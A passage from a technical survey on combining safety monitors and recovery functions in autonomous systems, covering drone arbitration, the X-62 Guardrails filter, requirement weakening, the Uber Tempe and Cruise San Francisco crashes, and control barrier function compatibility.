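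One of these flights also produced an unplanned interaction. As the drone approached a virtual building, the telemetry signal to the ground station weakened briefly. The autopilot's built-in failsafe started flying the drone to a landing site before the obstacle monitor had requested a hover. The pilot disconnected the research computer, made the drone hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. This did no harm, but the commercial autopilot contained a recovery loop outside the arbitrator's control, and a priority table cannot settle conflicts that don't reach it.

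The recovery functions were also modes of the same untrusted autopilot. If the autopilot could no longer control the drone, a command to land would not help. The Simplex proof assumes an independent, highly assured fallback controller, and Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need one for this case.

### A failing battery above a crowd

If the drone is over a crowd when the battery monitor estimates that less than 200 seconds of flight remain, the table requires it to land at once. The number of people below affects only the loss-of-control row, and no entry in that row for landing elsewhere has a higher priority than the battery alarm. If the row's entry is to land at the assigned site, the battery alarm overrides it. If the danger to the crowd is rated severe enough, the entry is also an immediate landing, so the drone descends towards the people in either case.

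At 5 metres per second, the drone can fly a kilometre in 200 seconds. Each side of the triangular test area was only about 600 metres long, so the drone could probably leave the crowd and land with time to spare. The system has the information needed to choose this option, since one monitor estimates the remaining flight time and another has a population map. But the arbitrator receives only the two requested actions and compares their ranks.

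Something similar happened in flight, without a battery problem. With the software's wind setting high enough to make loss of control "probable", the drone flew over a dense virtual crowd, and the system ordered an immediate landing because of the danger to the people below. The drone began to descend, and the pilot took over within seconds. A controlled descent may well be better than a fall, but the system should have treated the crowd as a reason to land elsewhere.

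At the end of the other flight described in detail, the battery monitor reported low charge and requested an immediate landing. The pilot put the drone into a hover, the ground operator confirmed the low charge, and the pilot flew back towards the launch point to land. The table did not allow for the pilot using the remaining charge to reach a better place to land.

Ranking the monitors' requests by consequence would help in some of these cases. The second phase of EVAA includes a monitor for avoiding people, and its request could outrank one that protects only the drone. But no fixed order of landing and leaving a crowd is right in every situation. A drone with 200 seconds left should leave the crowd before it lands, but one with five seconds left above a large crowd can't get clear, and flying on could turn a controlled landing into a fall.

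Ancel and colleagues planned further tests in 2024 on coordinating the system with one that detects and avoids traffic. They also planned to examine whether artificial intelligence could balance safety and efficiency better than fixed rules, which are easier to assure but can be limiting.

### One manoeuvre for several limits

Designers can avoid ranking recoveries if they find one manoeuvre that deals with every danger. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has tried this on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight software.

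*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), an earlier safety analysis of a neural-network flight controller for this aircraft, describes the alternative. Collision avoidance and the geofence have their own runtime assurance, while a separate monitor protects the aircraft's permitted flight envelope. If the aircraft breaks an envelope limit, this monitor disconnects the whole experimental system, including the collision and geofence functions, and gives control to a safety pilot. A collision-avoidance manoeuvre that was too violent could therefore switch off collision avoidance halfway through, and the outcome would depend on the pilot.

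*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer system, Guardrails, which gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. Each limit i has a function hᵢ that is positive while the aircraft respects the limit and falls to zero at the boundary. The system combines the limits by taking the smallest value, h = min hᵢ. It then simulates starting the backup manoeuvre immediately and finds the margin m, the smallest value of h during the manoeuvre. If m is positive and the manoeuvre ends in a safe condition, the aircraft still has a way out that respects all the limits at once.

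The command sent to the aircraft is

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βm)

where β is a constant that determines how early the system intervenes. For β = 1, the backup contributes about 5 per cent of the command when m is 3, 61 per cent when m is 0.5, and all of it when m is 0. This is a looser kind of safety filter, because it does not look for the smallest possible change.

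The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from the fence without bringing it closer to the floor or ceiling. The software also caps the commanded load factor, which is the force the pilot feels as a multiple of normal weight, to protect the pilot from excessive acceleration.

These limits still affect one another. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ. In one test with a cap of 4 g, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees, which requires 3.86 g in level flight. At 76 degrees it would have needed 4.13 g and could not have held its height within the cap. The radius of the turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed and g the acceleration of gravity. At 200 metres per second, a 75-degree turn has a radius of about 1,090 metres. If the designer lowered the cap to 2 g, the steepest level turn would be 60 degrees and the radius about 2,350 metres,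 so the system would have to intervene much further from the fence. Guardrails thus avoids a possible conflict between recoveries by shrinking the region in which the pilot has full control.

In September 2024, Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights while a human pilot tried to break the limits. In a combined test, the pilot dived towards the floor while flying directly at the fence. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and pulled up at 1 to 3 g, and the aircraft crossed neither limit. In other tests, the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The software had capped the command, but it relied on a simple model of the aircraft's response, and the real aircraft overshot.

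Singletary and colleagues also found that when the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as authority moved back and forth between pilot and backup. Mixing the two smoothly reduced the chatter of an ordinary switch but did not remove it. Taking the minimum protects the aircraft only from dangers that the designers have listed, and in some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

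Other traffic would be harder to add, because a level turn could take the aircraft towards another plane. Singletary and colleagues propose a different evasive manoeuvre for avoiding traffic. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) had already combined collision avoidance and geofencing in a single safety filter, tested in simulation, in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. Their design therefore had no separate recoveries to arbitrate. But their guarantee assumes that the aircraft can execute any command the filter produces, and they note that simply capping commands at the aircraft's physical limits would lose the guarantee.

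In July 2025, the company 3Laws Robotics and the Test Pilot School began extending Guardrails from human pilots to AI pilots. Aerospace America reports that the first phase connected Guardrails to an AI pilot in simulation, where it kept the aircraft safe even during unsafe manoeuvres. The proof behind Guardrails should also hold for AI pilots, because it places only mild conditions on the pilot's commands. The commands must vary with the aircraft's state without sudden jumps. Many neural networks satisfy this, though one that chooses between a few discrete manoeuvres might not.

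The real aircraft has also flown with AI agents. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) describes tests in April 2026 in which the agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62 towards an airborne target. The tests were meant to connect the sensor to the aircraft's controls, so they do not establish how well Guardrails would restrain an AI pilot in the air.

### Relaxing requirements instead of ranking them

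Sometimes no manoeuvre satisfies every requirement. This is part of what software engineers call the feature interaction problem, in which independently developed components, called features, work badly together. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) argues that fixed priorities sacrifice more than necessary. Its example is a drone carrying an organ for transplant when its battery runs low. One feature is designed to land the drone and another to get it to the hospital. If landing always has priority, the organ may be lost even when the battery would have lasted a little longer.

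Their method needs a numerical measure of how well the drone meets each requirement, so they write the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "for the next two seconds, the altitude stays above 5 metres". Each requirement has a robustness score, which is positive when the drone satisfies it and negative when it does not. If the altitude is 6 metres now, 3 metres after one second and 5.5 metres after two, the score is −2 because the lowest point is 2 metres under the limit.

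An engineer can weaken this requirement by lowering the altitude limit or shortening the period. If the limit drops from 5 metres to 2, the lowest point is 1 metre above it and the score rises from −2 to 1, so the degree of weakening is 3. If the requirement instead applies only to the present moment, the score is also 1. The engineer sets a maximum for each kind of change, so there is always a minimal requirement that the system may not weaken further.

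When two features conflict, a program called the resolver solves an optimisation problem. It chooses the new limits and the drone's next N actions together, so as to minimise

(degree of weakening of requirement 1) + (degree of weakening of requirement 2)

A model of the drone and its surroundings predicts the result of each sequence of actions, and the resolver considers only sequences that satisfy both weakened requirements. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program, in which all relations are linear and some of the unknowns are whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems. The drone then carries out the resolver's actions instead of those the two features proposed.

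In a simplified example, a drone is in a 24-metre gap between a boundary and a pursuing drone. It should stay 20 metres from the boundary and 10 metres from its pursuer. This takes 30 metres, so the requirements must be relaxed by at least 6 metres in total. The method minimises only this total, so it could relax one requirement by all 6 metres instead of relaxing each by 3. The formula also has no weights, so if one requirement is in metres and the other in percentage points of battery charge, the choice of units affects the result.

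Chu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated case studies, using the open-source drone software PX4. For each study, they ran 25 random scenarios four times each, twice with weakening and twice with a fixed priority. In the organ delivery study, the drone had to land when its battery fell below 40 per cent. The resolver could lower this threshold to 20 per cent but could not weaken the delivery deadline. In the surveillance study, the drone had to stay more than 10 metres from a pursuer and 20 metres from a boundary, and the resolver could reduce both distances to 2 metres.

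Weakening gave a higher average score over the two requirements than fixed priority in both studies. In the organ delivery study, the average was negative for both methods because a drone cannot both land and keep flying, but weakening reduced the overall violation. The average favours weakening because it treats both requirements as equally important, and the resolver is designed to give up as little of their scores as possible. Fixed priority did better on the requirement at the top of the list.

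Chu and colleagues had also expected weakening to guarantee the minimal requirements more reliably, but the results did not support this. In some scenarios of the surveillance study, the drone ended up in a position from which it could not avoid the boundary. The worst score for the boundary requirement was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with fixed priority. Since the score is the distance to the boundary minus 20 metres, weakening would put the drone about 2 metres past the boundary instead of 26, which still breaks the minimal requirement. Chu and colleagues therefore recommend fixed priority when one requirement is critical, and say that their method may not suit functions such as emergency braking.

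The calculation averaged about 0.28 seconds on a computer with a six-core processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. The drone's control loop allowed 0.5 seconds per cycle, so there were no noticeable delays. But the average does not rule out individual calculations that exceed this limit, and a drone may carry a weaker computer. More complicated requirements would also take longer. The experiments involved only two conflicting features at a time, and the model assumed that the pursuer flew straight at the drone at constant speed.

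For the drone with a failing battery above a crowd, this approach would offer the option that the Langley table lacks. An engineer could make "do not land on people" a requirement that the resolver may not weaken, and let the resolver lower the battery limit from 200 seconds to 60. At 5 metres per second, the extra 140 seconds would let the drone fly up to 700 metres to find a clear place to land. The resolver would need a reliable map of the people and an accurate estimate of the remaining charge. If a neural network supplied either, its errors would directly affect the resolver's calculation.

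A learned planner would cause less trouble. During a conflict the resolver replaces the planner's actions with its own, so it needs a written requirement for what the planner should achieve but does not depend on how the planner works. This keeps the resolver partly separate from the learned component, as long as the model of the surroundings is correct.

If no permitted weakening resolves the conflict, the resolver executes the action of one of the two features. An engineer who uses this method still has to choose that feature in advance.

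## Two driverless-car accidents: a brake withheld and a pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

A developer can switch off one of two conflicting safety loops instead of ranking them. Uber did this in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a woman and stopped. A recovery function, triggered by wrong information, then made the car pull over with her underneath.

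### Tempe: an emergency detected 1.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 45 mph along a lit road in Tempe. Uber had fitted it with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

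Uber's software classified each object that the radar, lidar and cameras detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions, and changed the car's speed or course if that path crossed the car's. But whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It also treated every "other" object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked the person consistently as a pedestrian. In Tempe, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

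| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
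| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

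### A one-second wait before braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where preventing a crash would take deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration changing faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software gave the operator no alert at this point. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

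If the danger remained after that second, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the crash. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe.

Under this rule, the wait began only when the car could no longer avoid the crash within the limits, but braking after the wait required that it could. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 28 metres ahead must brake at v²/(2d) = 7.1 metres per second squared to stop in time. That is just over the limit, so the wait begins. If the car holds its speed, the obstacle is 8 metres away a second later, and stopping would take 25 metres per second squared. The hard-braking branch can therefore run only if the car slows for some other reason, the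 obstacle moves, or the software revises its estimate.

The delay also used up nearly all the time in which braking could have helped. The car had about 22 metres left when the emergency began. If it had started braking then, within Uber's original limits, it would have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph. With the limit on how fast deceleration could change set at 20 metres per second cubed, the value Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. After the one-second wait, 0.2 seconds remained, and braking within the original limits would have slowed the car by about a quarter of a mile per hour. Allowing the car to brake to lessen a crash would have made almost no difference unless Uber had also removed the wait.

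The crash was "unavoidable" at 1.2 seconds only under those limits. Police tests at the site found that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate it would need just under 21 metres to stop from 43.2 mph, slightly less than the distance it had. In practice, the delay while the brakes built up force would probably have used up the difference.

### Why the Volvo's own brake was off

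The XC90 came from the factory with a separate emergency loop, which Volvo sold as City Safety. It used its own radar and camera to warn the driver of a collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's system drove.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for switching off City Safety. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to decide which command had priority if both systems asked for braking. Switching off City Safety resolved both problems but left the car without any loop that would brake hard when Uber's system would not.

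Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before. With no reaction from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These results probably overstate the system's performance. Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also specified only for speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when the simulated braking began. But the results have some independent support. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

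City Safety braked in the simulation only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency in the real car. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from what each system did after detecting the danger. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without providing all of its capabilities in another way, and that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced.

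When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, City Safety stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking commands take priority. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which system has priority depends on the circumstances. The rule is therefore more flexible than the fixed rankings used on aircraft, but harder to check, since someone has to show that it picks the right system in every circumstance.

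Uber also dropped action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At 45 mph the car has to react to objects much further away, so these tests may not have settled the original worry about false alarms.

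### San Francisco: a stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal stopped in the lane next to an empty Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed what happened next in a technical review that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with its California regulator.

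The car's software was no longer tracking the woman reliably, but it detected something in the road ahead. The car braked and steered slightly to the right a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

The collision detection subsystem, a separate part of the software, then determined the car's response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on who or what the car had hit, which part of the car was struck, and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

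The subsystem worked out the location of the impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the collision, the woman was so low and close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The subsystem placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It therefore ordered an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact.

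The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not count the car's position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed put even though the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise's review treats that mistake as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

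The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then set off again 1.83 seconds after the impact. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

A different monitor, designed to detect failures of the car, overrode the pull-over. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, and one rear wheel had turned a different amount from the others. The monitor treated this as a loss of driving ability and ordered a stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor reduced the harm even though it could not identify a person under the car.

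After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a person, so the pull-over did not result from a failure to recognise a human being. The software classified the victim correctly but got the location wrong. Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or actuator and no software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have had nothing to report before the car started moving.

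Cruise recalled the software in all 950 driverless cars and updated the collision detection subsystem. It estimated that the old version could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39 per cent at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5 per cent at one per 100 million. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, though a single event is weak evidence.

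Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that, with the update, the car would have stayed still in the October accident. There is little evidence from the road about how well the repair works in other situations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation, records that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its driving systems remained on public roads.

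### Inattention, oversight and the other driver

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

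Uber's management also contributed to the crash. The company had no safety division, rarely reviewed videos from the cameras facing its operators, and had replaced two-person crews with single operators a few months earlier. The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors weak state oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected. Better-designed control loops would not have corrected any of these problems, although a working emergency brake might have made the crash less deadly.

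The operator's role was still part of the composition. Uber's software could hold back the brakes because an attentive person was supposed to take over. The NTSB points out that people monitor automation less well the more rarely it fails, so the software's reliability weakened the operator attention it depended on. The software and the operator each relied on the other, much like the circular contracts described earlier.

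The one-second wait was also too short for a person to react. According to research cited in Cruise's review, attentive drivers take an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. The wait began without an alert, so an operator could help only if they had noticed the danger on their own.

In San Francisco, the Nissan driver caused the first collision and fled. Whether the Cruise car could have avoided the woman is a separate question from why it moved off with her underneath. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her, just as she landed in the lane, and thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman uses the same figure to argue that a computer reacting immediately could have stopped in time. He adds that the car was already tracking the woman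 and the Nissan on converging paths, but its planning software checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route, so it ignored the coming collision in the next lane.

The filing also contains a law firm's investigation into how Cruise informed the authorities. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators for the company's failure the next day to explain the dragging. This helps explain why California suspended Cruise's permit, but not why the car pulled over.

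### What a formal check would have found

A check of the Tempe car would need to model everything that could apply the brakes: Uber's system, City Safety and the operator. The requirement is that at least one of them brakes hard whenever a collision with a person is imminent. A model checker, a program that searches every combination of conditions for one that breaks a requirement, would find such a combination. City Safety is off while Uber's system is driving, and Uber's system does not brake hard if the crash is too close to avoid within Uber's limits. If the operator is also looking away, none of the three brakes hard and the requirement fails.

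This model could ignore radar, lidar and classification. Checking it would also show that if the car approached a stationary obstacle at constant speed, it could never brake hard after the one-second wait. If the engineers had written contracts for the two sensing systems, a check could also have flagged the radar problem, because City Safety's contract would include the assumption that no other nearby radar used its frequency. Each of these faults can be fixed by changing the design, without a better neural network.

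But the same check would have missed the long delay before Uber's software registered an emergency. The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, and the car needed about 41 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. A proof based on the assumption that the software could predict her path from the first detection would have shown that the car could stop with more than 60 metres to spare. But the software kept changing how it classified her, which took up over four seconds before the emergency rule applied.

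City Safety had its own sensors and did not depend on those classifications. Leaving it on would have protected against the missing braking command and also against some of Uber's perception errors, unless the same conditions misled both sets of sensors.

For the Cruise car, the natural requirement is that it never moves while a person is underneath. Whether the design passes the check depends on how the model treats the reported impact location. If the model assumes that the report is always correct and that only people hit by the front of the car can end up beneath it, every such collision leads to an emergency stop and the design passes. The switching rule is unambiguous, and the subsystem followed it in the accident.

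If the report may be wrong, the check fails immediately, because a person can be lying under the car while the subsystem reports a side impact and the car moves off. This counterexample matches the accident, but it is easy to find, because almost any design fails if its inputs can be arbitrarily wrong. As in the earlier example of the misjudged distance to a wall, a useful proof needs a limit on the errors. The engineers would have had to show that the car correctly locates a person in every position a collision could leave them in, including flat on the ground and too close for the lidar. A later section looks at attempts to include a perception network in the proof.

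Neither investigation provides enough information to judge the learned components precisely. Exponent describes Cruise's prediction software as based on deep learning, but most details of perception and collision detection are blacked out in the public version of its review. The decisive mistake may have come from a neural network, from ordinary code that interpreted its output, or from the lidar's blind spot. The composition problem is the same whichever it was, because the recovery relied on a location that nothing else in the car confirmed.

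Cruise's remedy was to improve that judgement, whereas Koopman proposes making the car's safety depend on it less. After a collision, the car would wait briefly for remote staff, and would not move until the position of every vulnerable road user was clear. In control terms, this latches the stop, as the F-16 system latches its recovery. If the software then misjudged where the person was, the car would not immediately start moving.

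Waiting leaves the car standing in traffic. Cruise had already faced public criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the decision to pull over so quickly. The wait could have been short in this case, because remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the woman.

But a release that depends on remote staff also needs a working connection and relies on their judgement. Staff in Cruise's remote centre could see and hear that the car had hit a pedestrian. Twenty minutes later, the company's incident team still classed the accident as a minor collision, based on what the remote centre had told them.

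## Robots with several safety filters acting at once

Uber and Volvo had two systems that could brake the same car and no rule for combining them, so Uber switched one off. Robotics researchers often avoid this choice by using control barrier functions to write every safety requirement as an inequality, then solving for a command that satisfies all the inequalities at once. Sometimes no such command exists, and much recent research is about proving in advance that one always will.

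### From a barrier function to a filter

A control barrier function is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. It must also meet a condition on how fast it can fall. At every state in the safe set, at least one command that the actuators can carry out must give

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant called the gain. Well inside the safe set h is large, so it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero. If h obeys this condition, it stays above h(0)e^(−αt) and never becomes negative. The safe set is therefore a controlled invariant set, and the inequality identifies commands that keep the robot inside it.

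Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at a commanded speed u, and h is its distance from the wall. Then h falls at the rate u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With a gain α of 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away.

To turn this into a safety filter, let u₀ be the command that the robot's main controller proposes. In every control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

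minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For most robot models dh/dt depends linearly on the command, which makes this a quadratic program that standard software solves reliably. If u₀ satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the nearest command that does. In the wall example, it caps the speed at αh. The proposed command can come from a neural network, because the inequality contains only the robot's state and its equations of motion. The Simplex architecture provides the same separation.

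Most robots control forces rather than speeds, so a command changes the robot's speed first and its distance to the wall only afterwards. Engineers therefore define a second function, dh/dt + α₁h, which must stay positive, and apply the barrier condition to it with a second gain. A low first gain, α₁, makes the robot slow down earlier.

### Two valid filters and no safe command

Each further requirement adds an inequality to the same quadratic program. But Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* that each barrier function may have a safe command even when no single command is safe for all of them.

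A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at no less than 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 metres per second squared. A second car follows 10 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver reacts one second after the first car starts braking, and its brakes can deliver 6 metres per second squared. The second car therefore travels 20 metres before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, a total of 53.3 metres. To avoid being hit from behind, the first car must travel at least 53.3 − 10 = 43.3 metres before it stops. This limits its braking to 20²/(2 × 43.3), or about 4.6 metres per second squared, which is less than the 5 it needs to avoid the obstacle.

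Braking gently first and harder later would not help, because the first car must travel 43.3 metres to avoid being hit by the follower, and only 40 are available. With a gap of 15 metres, the first car needs to travel only 38.3 metres, and the upper limit on its braking rate rises to about 5.2. Any constant rate between 5 and 5.2 then avoids both collisions. The smallest gap that leaves a safe option is 13.3 metres.

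The car could meet either requirement alone. With brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared, it can stop in 25 metres, and without the obstacle it could keep driving. The situation with the 10-metre gap therefore belongs to two controlled invariant sets, one for each danger. But every command eventually takes the car out of one of them, so their intersection is not controlled invariant. The conflict comes from the follower's weaker brakes. If they also delivered 8 metres per second squared, the follower would need 45 metres in total, and the first car could stop safely.

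The filters would have to keep the car within a smaller set of states. At this speed, and for gaps of 10 metres or more, a safe option exists only if the distance to the obstacle and the gap behind add up to at least 53.3 metres. In the example, the total is 50 metres. The car could have avoided both collisions by starting to brake 3.3 metres, or a sixth of a second, earlier. A filter that uses only one of the two distances cannot apply this test.

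If an engineer runs the two filters one after the other, their order acts as a fixed priority, because the last filter determines the final command. With the rear filter last, the car brakes at 4.6 and hits the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second. With the front filter last, it brakes at 5 and the follower runs into it at a closing speed of about 3 metres per second. Engineers who combine the filters in a single quadratic program often add slack variables, which let the command violate an inequality in exchange for a penalty. The program then always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe, as with the weakened requirements for drones described earlier.

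### Proving that the inequalities are compatible

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call a group of constraints compatible at a state if at least one command u satisfies them all. To test this exactly, they write each constraint as c + d·u ≥ 0, where c and d depend on the state, and consider every set of non-negative weights for which the terms containing u cancel in the weighted sum. The constraints are compatible if and only if the weighted sum of the constants c is never negative for these weights.

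For the two cars, let u be the braking rate. The constraints are −5 + u ≥ 0 and 4.6 − u ≥ 0. Adding them cancels u and gives −0.4 ≥ 0, which is false, so no braking rate satisfies both. With the 15-metre gap, the second constraint becomes 5.2 − u ≥ 0. The sum is then 0.2 ≥ 0, which is true, and any braking rate from 5 to 5.2 satisfies both.

Cohen and colleagues then identify a class of systems that always passes the test. In this class, the robot has as many limited quantities as inputs, each quantity has a lower and an upper limit, and the inputs can influence each quantity independently of the others. The terms containing u can then cancel only between the lower and upper limits of the same quantity. This leaves a positive multiple of the distance between the two limits, so the test never fails.

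One example is a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its two inputs are total thrust and turning moment, and its two limited quantities are height and tilt. The tilt has to stay below 90 degrees because a drone on its side cannot change its height with thrust. Limiting the horizontal position as well is difficult, since tilt is already one of the two limited quantities.

This filter needs almost no computation. With a suitable measure of the change to the command, the solution is an explicit formula, so the robot needs no optimisation software. That matters in aerospace, where requirements often rule out running an optimiser inside a control loop. However, Cohen and colleagues assume unlimited actuators, and the drone could be descending so fast that the formula requires more thrust than its motors can produce. The theorem doesn't cover the two cars either, because one brake has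 to control two distances.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, include actuator limits and allow several requirements to place competing limits on the same input, but they mostly assume that the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear. They group the constraints that act on the same combination of inputs. Each constraint in a group sets a lower or an upper bound on a single number, as with the braking rate of the first car. If the command can set these numbers independently, a safe command exists exactly when, in every group, the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound. The actuator limits count as further bounds.

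Before the robot moves, an engineer can check a whole region of states this way with a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The same program can find gains that make the constraints compatible throughout the region. Another test detects conflicts that remain however high the engineer sets a shared final gain. In those cases the engineer has to change the design, for example by shrinking the set that the filter protects.

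In one example from Mousavi and colleagues, an object moves along a line and can accelerate at no more than 2 in either direction. One of its five safety limits is h = position + velocity + 1 ≥ 0. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, h is 0.2, so the object is within this limit. But with a gain of 1, the barrier condition is −2.8 + u + 0.2 ≥ 0, which requires an acceleration u of at least 2.6. The original design treated this state as safe even though the actuator could not satisfy the condition. The researchers halved the first-stage gain on the two position limits, which forces the object to slow down earlier and removes this state from the protected set. They then used the linear program to show that any final gain of at least 7/19 (about 0.37) works everywhere in the smaller set.

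They also simulated an aircraft with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load, controlled by only the ailerons and rudder. A filter that handled the first two limits let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. The new filter kept all three within their limits, with a peak sideways load of 0.00771 g. Each cycle required only fixed arithmetic and two operations that clamp a number between bounds. The proof covers the linear model used in the design, but the simulated aircraft was nonlinear, so the simulation tested the filter outside the conditions covered by the proof.

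### Safe sets joined by "or"

The two-car problem would be easier if the first car could also change lanes. It would then be safe if it could either stop or swerve, so its safe set would be the union of two sets, each of which accounts for both the obstacle and the follower. A union of controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant, because every state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and the robot can take a control action that keeps it in that set.

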